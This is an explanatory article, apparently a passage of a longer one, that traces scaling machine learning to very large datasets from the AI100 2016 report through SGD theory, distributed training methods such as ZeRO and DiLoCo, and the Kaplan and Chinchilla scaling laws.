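# Scaling machine learning to very large datasets: the research direction named in AI100's 2016 report and what became of it

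## What the 2016 report said, and how machines then learned from very large datasets

Large-scale machine learning is machine learning on datasets too large for ordinary training methods. In machine learning, programmers collect examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and run an algorithm that fits a model to them, instead of writing out the rules for the task themselves. More examples generally give a better model, but they also take longer to process, so a method that works well on ten thousand examples may take far too long on a billion. In September 2016, a panel of experts at Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) listed large-scale machine learning first among eleven "hot" areas of AI research.

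AI100 began in the autumn of 2014, and its organisers plan to continue it for at least a hundred years. Every five years a standing committee appoints a study panel to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. The project follows the pattern of a smaller study in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought AI researchers together with scholars of law, philosophy and cognitive science. The committee recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair the first panel. Its seventeen members wrote AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Most of that report concerns transport, health care, policing and other parts of life in a typical North American city, but a short survey near the front lists research areas.

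The third AI100 report, "AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of ...", appeared in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its twelve main findings. The first is that increasing amounts of data and computing power drove the main advances in generative AI over the previous five years, and that both are now running into limits.

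### The passage on large-scale machine learning

The 2016 panel gave the subject three sentences, in which it named no algorithm and cited no paper. It began from the view that researchers understood many of the basic problems of machine learning well, and it gave supervised and unsupervised learning as examples. In supervised learning each example comes with the right answer. In unsupervised learning there are no answers, and the task is to find structure in the data, such as groups of customers with similar habits. A major focus of current work, the panel continued, was "to scale existing algorithms to work with extremely large data sets". (In the overview of the report the wording is a little broader and takes in the design of new algorithms as well.)

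The panel illustrated this with the number of times an algorithm reads its data. Traditional methods could make several passes over a dataset, but modern ones made only one. In some cases, only "sublinear" methods, which look at a fraction of the data, were practical.

The opening claim was true of some models but doubtful for others. Three months earlier, in a survey of the same field, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) had treated text classification as a well-established success, but wrote that machine learning had succeeded at speech and image recognition "in a much more enigmatic manner that leaves many questions unanswered". Those successes came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The AI100 panel gave deep learning its own entry, directly after large-scale machine learning, and did not discuss in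 it how many passes over the data a neural network needs.

The panel called the areas on its list "hot" because, by one metric or another, they were receiving more attention than others at the time. It added that they were not necessarily more important or valuable. Some had been unpopular a few years before.

### How a model learns from examples

A simple model can decide whether a news story is about politics. It gives each word in a fixed vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the story and subtracts a threshold. If the result is positive, it labels the story political. For RCV1, a standard research collection of news stories, the vocabulary has 47,152 words, so the model has 47,152 weights and one threshold. These numbers are the model's parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

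To do that, one needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. A common choice for this task is log(1 + e^(−hy)), where h is the model's score and y is 1 for a political story and −1 for any other. If the score is 2, the loss is about 0.13 for a political story and about 2.13 for a story about football. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the examples.

That average is only a stand-in for what the user wants, a low loss on stories the program has never processed. Bottou and colleagues point out that a program which memorised every training example would make no errors on those examples but would be useless on anything else.

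The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again at the new position, and repeats. For a dataset of n examples the rule is:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (average of the n gradients, one per example)

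Every step therefore requires a reading of the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to a 1951 paper by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, replaces the average by the gradient of a single example picked at random:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (gradient of one random example)

In practice, programmers often use a small batch of examples instead of one. A single step may well go in the wrong direction, because an odd story is a poor guide to the rest, but on average the steps go in the right direction.

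An epoch is one complete pass over the data. In each epoch, gradient descent takes one step, while SGD takes one per example. With a billion examples, a full gradient step takes as much computation as a billion SGD steps. The full step is more accurate, but probably not a billion times more useful. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset made of ten copies of a smaller one. A full gradient step takes ten times as long on the larger set and yields exactly the same correction, while SGD behaves identically on both. Real datasets seldom contain exact copies, but large ones contain many examples that are nearly the same.

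The survey also includes a test on RCV1 of SGD against L-BFGS, a more sophisticated method that uses the full dataset for every step. Over the first ten epochs, SGD reduced the training loss much faster. Most of its progress came at the very start, and the survey describes a drastic slowdown after one or two epochs as common in practice. It explains the slowdown with an example by the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each training example is best fit by a different value of it between −1 and 1. If the parameter starts far to the left of this range, a step based on any example moves it right, toward the best overall value. Once the parameter is between −1 and 1, some examples move it left and others move it right, so single-example steps begin to cancel out.

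### Why one pass can be enough

Eight years before the panel reported, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, had worked out when it pays to stop early. They compared the expected loss of a trained model with that of the best conceivable predictor, and split the difference into a sum:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model cannot express the best predictor. A model that adds up word weights, for instance, cannot represent word order. Estimation error arises because the parameters that best fit the collected examples differ somewhat from those that would best fit all possible examples, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops before it reaches the best fit.

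Textbook theory had mostly ignored the optimisation error, on the assumption that the computer would run until that error was negligible. But fitting the training examples to six decimal places makes little sense when the examples determine the answer only to two. The computing time is better used on more examples, if more are available.

Bottou and Bousquet therefore defined a learning problem as small-scale if it is limited by the number of available examples, and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. The same dataset can pose either kind of problem, depending on the computer.

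They then compared how long each algorithm takes to bring the training loss within a tolerance ρ of its minimum. Computing the gradient of one example costs about the same in both methods, so it is enough to count those computations. Leaving out constant factors, gradient descent needs

n × κ × log(1/ρ)

and SGD needs

ν × κ² / ρ.

Here κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss near its minimum, and ν is larger when the gradients of individual examples differ more. The number of examples, n, appears in the formula for gradient descent but not in the one for SGD. With κ = 100, ν = 10 and ρ = 0.001, chosen only for illustration, the counts are as follows.

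| Examples in the dataset | Gradient computations, gradient descent | Gradient computations, SGD | Passes over the data, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 6.9 million | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 691 billion | 100 million | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 6.9 trillion | 100 million | 0.01 |

Gradient descent reaches the tolerance much faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the small dataset. The two methods are equally fast at about 145,000 examples, and with a billion examples SGD reaches the tolerance after reading a tenth of the data.

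Bottou and Bousquet let each algorithm use as many examples as suited it, so gradient descent did not have to process all billion, and SGD still had the lower error on new data. They remark that the stochastic methods generalise best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". Bottou and colleagues give a simplified version of the calculation. Let the error be 1/n plus the optimisation error, and let T be the computing budget. The best achievable error is then proportional to 1/T for SGD and to (log T + 1)/T for gradient descent. For a budget of a billion gradient computations, and again ignoring constant factors, the error of gradient descent is about 22 times as large. The calculation assumes 1/n, the most favourable rate that elementary statistics allows, so if anything it understates SGD's advantage.

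During the first pass over the data, when every example is new, SGD directly lowers the expected loss on unseen data, and its error falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Once it reuses examples, that guarantee covers only the loss on the training set. For losses with a well-defined single minimum, no algorithm that uses k noisy gradients can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/k. One pass over n examples therefore already achieves the best possible rate, and later passes can improve only the constant factor.

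However, the constant grows with κ and can be large, so on a badly conditioned problem a second or tenth pass may be worth the time. The guarantee also depends on a suitable step size, which is rarely known in advance. The RCV1 test required repeated runs of SGD to find a good step size, so the data was read more times than the plot of a single run shows. SGD is also awkward to divide among many machines, since each small correction changes parameters that all of them share.

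Some modern methods also still made repeated passes. Around 2016, many researchers were interested in gradient aggregation, a group of methods that store or recompute gradients for examples already visited and use them to cancel out noise in later steps. Returning to the same examples lets these methods reach the minimum of the training loss much faster than SGD. The panel's remark that modern methods "are designed to make only a single pass" was therefore too sweeping even for research on simple models.

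### Reading only part of the data

Sublinear methods extend this argument by using only part of the data. If SGD reaches the required accuracy after a tenth of a pass, it doesn't need the remaining examples. Bottou and Bousquet noted that on a large training set, the algorithm may finish without visiting every example. The National Research Council's *The Seven Computational Giants of Massive Data Analysis* (2013) accordingly describes SGD as a random sampling approach to gradient descent.

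The simplest case is estimation. Suppose a company has a trained spam filter and a billion labelled emails that played no part in its training, and wants to know how often the filter is wrong. It can run the filter on all of them, or on a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the risk that a sample misleads. For m independent random examples and a margin t,

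probability that the sample error rate is off by t or more ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

If t is 0.01, for one percentage point, and the right-hand side is 0.05, for 95% confidence, then m is log(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 emails. This number doesn't depend on the size of the full collection, so the same sample size would do for a million emails or a trillion, as long as the draw is truly random. For a margin of half a percentage point, the company needs four times as many emails, about 73,800.

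Sampling works poorly for rare cases. If one email in 100,000 carries a particular kind of fraud, the billion emails contain about 10,000 cases, which is plenty to study, but a random sample of 18,400 has an 83% chance of containing none. The filter could miss every such email and the estimated error rate would barely change. The National Academies, which published the Council's report, describe a remedy from medical statistics, which is to sample people with a disease at a higher rate than people without it. This works only if someone already knows each case's outcome.

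Training on a sample has the same weakness. In the news classifier, a story provides information only about the weights of the words it contains, and a typical RCV1 story contains fewer than 1,000 of the 47,152 words. A modest sample is enough to learn reliable weights for common words, but a word that occurs in one story in 100,000 requires a great many stories. This is one reason companies with enormous datasets wanted to use all of their data, and why the panel presented sublinear methods as something for "some cases".

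Other techniques replace the data with a small summary called a sketch, which the computer updates as the data arrive and later uses to answer one type of question approximately. For example, a computer can estimate the number of distinct visitors to a website by using a fixed scrambling rule to turn each visitor's address into a number between 0 and 1, and storing only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits produce the same number, so they don't affect the estimate. If the smallest number is about 0.001, there have been roughly 1,000 different visitors, and averaging over many scrambling rules makes the estimate reliable. The Council says that such methods give up certainty for speed and offer a guarantee that holds with high probability. Researchers had worked on the counting problem since 1985 but did not find an optimal algorithm until 2010.

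A coreset is a small, usually weighted set of examples chosen so that a particular objective function, such as the average distance from an example to its nearest cluster centre, has nearly the same value on the coreset as on the full data. A slow algorithm can then run many times on the coreset.

The panel's definition, methods that look at only a fraction of the data, describes sampling but fits these summaries loosely. A sketch of website visitors has to process every visit, and building a coreset normally takes at least one reading of the data. These summaries save memory and later computation. The Council used "sublinear" in this wider sense and included streaming, where data arrive in quick succession and the computer can store only a part.

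### Linear models and deep networks

Bottou and Bousquet proved their results for models in which the parameters enter linearly, as the word weights do, and for convex losses, where an algorithm cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Many of the largest learning systems on the web were of this kind, including models that predict whether a visitor will click on an advertisement. The panel's account of single-pass learning is a fair description of these systems, because new examples arrive with every page view and computing time runs out long before the data do.

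Deep networks do not meet these conditions because their loss is not convex, and Bottou and colleagues call finding the overall minimum intractable. The theoretical guarantees are weaker in this case. In *Optimization for Big data*, lecture slides from the University of Washington, Kakade counts the gradient computations needed to come close to a stationary point, where the loss is locally flat. For a tolerance ε and n training examples, gradient descent needs on the order of n/ε computations and SGD needs on the order of 1/ε². The number for SGD still does not depend on the size of the dataset, but a stationary point need not be a good solution.

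In practice, engineers who trained image-recognition networks in those years ran SGD for dozens of epochs over the same photographs, often with random crops and mirror images to add variety. They probably did this because people had to label the photographs, which made new examples slow and costly to add, whereas another epoch needed only more time on a graphics processor. The limit was the number of examples, so by Bottou and Bousquet's definition image recognition was closer to a small-scale problem, however large its datasets seemed at the time. Engineers also kept some examples aside and often stopped training when the loss on those no longer fell, since further training would only have fitted the network more closely to the photographs it already had.

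Neural networks later came to fit the single-pass description, when developers trained language models on web text. This text needs no labels, and there was far more of it than developers could at first process.

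## Spreading the training over many machines, 2012 to 2026

Even a single pass over a very large dataset can take years on one computer. The obvious remedy is to use many computers, but the steps of SGD have to run one after another, so engineers divide the work inside each step. The most common way to do this is data parallelism. On 256 processors, for example, it works as follows:

1. Every processor stores a complete copy of the model, with identical parameters.
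2. The program draws a batch of 8,192 examples and gives 32 of them to each processor.
3. Each processor computes the average gradient for its own 32 examples.
4. The processors exchange these gradients over the network and average them.
5. Each processor updates its copy with that average, so the copies stay identical.

The result is essentially the step one processor would have taken on all 8,192 examples. But no processor can begin the next step until the slowest has delivered its gradient.

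### Parameter servers

*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, a Google system that divided the training data into portions and ran a copy of the model on each. A parameter server, itself spread over many machines, stored the current parameters. Each copy fetched the parameters, computed a gradient on a small batch and sent it back, and the server applied it without waiting for the other copies. If one machine failed, the other copies kept training.

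The drawback is that gradients go stale. While one copy computes, others change the parameters, so the gradient it produces is for a slightly older version of the model. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that theory offered little assurance this was safe for deep networks, but they found that it worked remarkably well in practice. Giving each parameter its own step size helped, as did letting a single copy do the first part of the training alone. They trained a speech recognition network on a cluster in less than a tenth of the time a graphics processing unit (GPU) needed to reach the same accuracy.

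Extra machines often helped much less than that. When Google's engineers split one copy of the speech network over eight machines, the best number for a network of that size, it ran only 2.2 times as fast as on one. Xing, Ho and colleagues (2016) reported similar results in *Strategies and Principles of Distributed Machine Learning on Big Data*. Leading programs for topic models, which find recurring subjects in large collections of text, ran less than twice as fast on four times as many machines. Deep learning on Spark, a general system for processing large datasets, had not yet run five times as fast on ten times as many. Xing and colleagues blamed mathematical errors in the topic-model software, and attributed part of Spark's slowness to waiting for the slowest machine in every round.

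### Larger batches and their limit

A year later, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, showed how well synchronous averaging could work. Training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs took them 29 hours on 8 GPUs with a batch of 256 images, but only one hour on 256 GPUs with a batch of 8,192, with the same accuracy. The larger system got about 90% of the ideal speedup, partly because the GPUs averaged the gradients for one layer while still computing those for the next.

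Making the batch 32 times as large cuts the number of steps by the same factor, from roughly 450,000 to 14,000 for 90 epochs on about 1.28 million photographs. Each step then has to move the parameters further, so Goyal and colleagues also multiplied the step size, or learning rate, by 32. If the parameters hardly change over 32 small steps, the gradients along the way are nearly the same as at the start, and one step 32 times as large ends in nearly the same place. This assumption fails early in training, when the network changes quickly, so they added a warm-up period that raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs.

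Accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 8,000 images per batch, but this limit depended partly on technique. Within months, Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, used a different warm-up and a batch of about 32,000 on 1,024 GPUs to train the same network in 15 minutes to a comparable accuracy of 74.9%.

There is also a limit that better technique does not remove. Once the gradient of a batch is close to the gradient over all possible data, more examples cannot improve it much. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measure this with the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is

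noise scale = (sum of the variances of the gradient's entries across examples) / (squared length of the average gradient).

The best progress that one step can make is then

progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size).

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it almost doubles the progress. When the two are equal, a step makes half the maximum progress, and after that the gains soon run out. Over a whole run, this gives a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples processed E:

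(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Suppose a task needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples. Its critical batch size is then 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
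| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum computation. If that size is 1,000, increasing the batch to 10,000 saves less than half of the steps and requires five and a half times as much computation.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that the derivation rests on many unfounded assumptions, but across eight tasks the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of game moments for programs that played Dota 2. The noise scale rises during training as the loss falls, so a batch that is wastefully large at the start may be efficient later.

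For language models, engineers measure batch size in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues had fitted a year earlier, in which the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. If the data double, the critical batch size grows by about 39%, so the number of steps still has to grow by about 44%, and adding machines cannot fully offset the extra training time. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns speed, from the batch size that gives the best final model. Researchers know less about the latter because the experiments are so expensive.

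### Models too large for one chip

Data parallelism requires a complete copy of the model on every processor. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, calculate how much memory that takes with Adam, a widely used refinement of SGD. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that Adam maintains, which makes 16 bytes. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs

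175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes,

or at least 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The true number is higher, because a GPU must also store activations, the intermediate results that it needs to compute the gradient. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters and a batch of 32 text sequences, the activations took about 60 gigabytes. Computing most of them a second time, instead of storing them, reduced this to about 8 gigabytes for a third more computation.

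One solution is pipeline parallelism, which gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. Each chip passes its results to the next. With four chips and an undivided batch, only one chip works at a time. If engineers cut the batch into 12 pieces, the chips can work on different pieces at once, and each is idle about 20% of the time. But with more chips, keeping idle time this low requires more pieces and hence a larger batch, which can slow the learning.

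Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside each layer among several chips. The chips have to exchange results at every layer, which is practical only over very fast connections. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers, each GPU reached less than 5% of its peak speed.

ZeRO, a form of sharded training, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicate storage. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, ordinary data parallelism stores the same 120 gigabytes on every GPU. ZeRO stores a different sixty-fourth on each, just under 2 gigabytes, and each GPU fetches the other parameters when it needs them, which increases communication by 50%. Sharding only the gradients and Adam's values cuts memory by up to a factor of eight and adds no communication.

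Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and processes each token with only a few of them. Expert parallelism divides such a model further by placing the experts on different chips, but the chips then have to send tokens back and forth, which causes delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), hides most of this delay by dividing the experts into small groups. While the chips compute with one group, they send the tokens for the next. For its larger model, DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of network speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that a faster network than this would bring little benefit.

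Large runs combine several of these methods, and engineers often find the best combination by trial. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of that Japanese model timed the feasible combinations of tensor, expert, pipeline and data parallelism on the machines available and chose the fastest.

### Hardware failures in long runs

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a recent run in detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs in 21.9 days. The engineers divided layers and experts only among GPUs in the same rack, where the connections are fastest, and sharded the optimiser's values. They used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the run and left the rest as spares for other work.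 Each step processed about 50 million tokens and took about three seconds. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of about 44 million tokens for this much data, though this use extends the formula far beyond the 152 billion tokens considered in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*.

The run stopped and recovered 103 times, or about once every five hours. Power faults sometimes disabled the whole cluster, and expired login credentials once crashed the job. After a failure, the engineers restarted every GPU from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the full training state. Beam's checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, and the system saved one every 250 steps. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but full speed returned only gradually, so a typical restart delayed training by about an hour.

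Reflection reports a goodput of 77.0%, meaning that the GPUs spent that share of the 21.9 days on steps that contributed to the final model. The remaining time includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. Excluding those days, goodput was about 83%. For the last fifth of the steps, after better fault detection and other fixes, it was 92.3%.

Failures interrupt training more often as the number of chips grows. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours (*MoFa*, 2025). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes at that scale. A full restart then takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

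Salpekar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore divide the GPUs into 10 to 20 large groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. The restarted group copies the current state from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress. After the update, all groups have the same parameters. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, the method reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. The evidence that the method does not harm the model is weaker because it comes from experiments on 256 GPUs.

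Some faults do not stop the run. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million, and engineers had to trace the error to the faulty server.

Small trials do not reveal every problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 GPUs in which a storage bottleneck appeared with about 60 servers, although tests on two to four servers had shown no sign of it.

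### Training across distant sites

Meta placed its groups in several neighbouring buildings, where messages between GPUs take 30 times as long as within a rack. Connections between distant cities are slower still, which makes averaging gradients at every step impractical. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the sites exchange data only once every H steps, for example every 100. Between exchanges, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. It then calculates how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these movements, treat the average as a gradient, and use it to take one large step from the last shared parameters. All sites continue from the result.

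In the original version, the sites send the whole model at once and wait for one another. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, but a slow site can still delay the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) keeps slow sites from holding up the others. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones if there is time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. The design returns to the parameter server of 2012, and Jeff Dean, first author on the DistBelief paper, advised the project.

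The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups of chips, goodput was 88%, against 58% for data parallelism that continues without the failed chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions scored almost the same with either method, 69.8 against 69.7 on text tests and 58.6 against 59.4 on image tests. The new method needed about a hundredth of the network capacity.

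*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats lower-quality averaging as a drawback of reduced communication and looks for better ways to combine the copies. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) loosens the synchronisation further, letting the copies agree only approximately. In its experiments, the chips spent much less time waiting, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly less well.

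Google's team found that its method performs better relative to ordinary data parallelism as models grow, which is encouraging for larger runs. But the largest model the team tested had 9 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of Beam's total.

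## Scaling laws and foundation models, from 2017

By 2017, engineers could train a network on hundreds of chips at once, but they had little idea how much a larger dataset would improve the result. Theory mostly predicted that error falls in proportion to 1/m or 1/√m for m training examples. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested this prediction in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using roughly 50 years of GPU time. They divided large training sets into random subsets, each about twice the size of the last, searched for the best model for each subset and measured its error on separate examples.

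In all the tasks they tried, the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here a and b are constants. Every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b), so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The measured exponents were much smaller than theory predicted. The values in the last column of the table follow from the exponents if the power law continues.

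| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction (1/√m) | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Machine translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting characters in text | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting words in text | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Better network designs lowered the whole line but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect similar relative gains on large ones. The power law does not hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. With enough data, wrong labels and ambiguous examples must eventually stop the error from falling, though none of the real tasks reached that point.

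In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used a Google collection of 300 million images, about 250 times as many as ImageNet. An algorithm had labelled the images using the surrounding web pages and users' behaviour. About 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses were labelled "tortoise".

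The data still helped. Sun and colleagues first trained a network on this collection, which is called pretraining, and then trained it further on smaller, cleaner datasets for particular tasks. On a standard test of locating objects in photographs, the network scored 36.7, compared with 34.3 after pretraining on ImageNet. Between 10 million and 300 million images, performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Logarithmic growth cannot continue indefinitely when the maximum score is 100, but over a thirtyfold range it can look much like a power law. The score was still rising between the second and fourth passes through the data, so one pass was not enough in this case. Four passes took two months on 50 GPUs.

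### Learning from unlabelled text

Training a language model on text does not require human labels. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The right answer is the token that does come next, so a page of 500 tokens provides almost 500 examples. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The loss for one token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% after "The capital of France is", the loss is 0.69. If it gives "Paris" 5%, the loss is 3.0.

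Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on scale. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found three power laws, each of which applies when nothing else limits the model:

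- With N parameters, the loss is (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%.
- With D tokens of data, the loss is (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, so doubling the data lowers it by about 6%.
- With the best use of a computing budget C, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), so doubling the budget lowers it by about 3%.

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

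For a developer with a fixed budget, the practical question is how to divide it between parameters and data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the computer calculates the gradient. Training compute, the total number of operations, is therefore roughly

C = 6 × N × D.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, while the amount of data grows as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times as large but trains on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Large models learned more from each token, so it was better to train a very large one and stop long before its loss levelled off.

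Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and used slightly less data.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. If data grows much more slowly than compute, the loss predicted from compute will fall below the minimum that the law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. Gopher's training used 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which is within that range.

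### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss by the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a single pass over limited data. This is close to Bottou and Bousquet's 2008 division of the error, with A/N^α corresponding to the approximation error and B/D^β combining the estimation and optimisation errors. Hoffmann and colleagues cite Robbins and Monro's 1951 paper on SGD for the rate at which B/D^β can shrink.

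They estimated the best division of a budget in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. The loss formed a valley, because small models lacked capacity and large ones processed too few tokens. A parabola fitted to each valley gave the best size, which grew as C^0.49.
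3. They fitted the formula to all the final losses at once, which gave C^0.46.

All three results imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each. By this standard, Gopher was about four times too large. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher.

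Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took much less computation to run. Some of the improvement may have come from a better optimiser and more precise storage of the parameters, both of which helped in smaller trials.

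The formula explains the result. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected its constants to E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula gives the following losses.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
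| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Chinchilla's total loss was only slightly lower than Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's team to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run. A short run therefore ended while the learning rate was still high, which made training on little data look worse than it was.

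This turned out to be a minor factor. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 method in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. The table shows how the exponent for the best model size changed on one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Method of 2020 | 0.84 |
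| Also counting the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

In the 2020 experiments, the learning-rate warm-up lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, although some small models should have finished training before then. The fixed batch of about 520,000 tokens was also too large for small models and left them only a few hundred steps. Both errors made small models appear to need more data than they did, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

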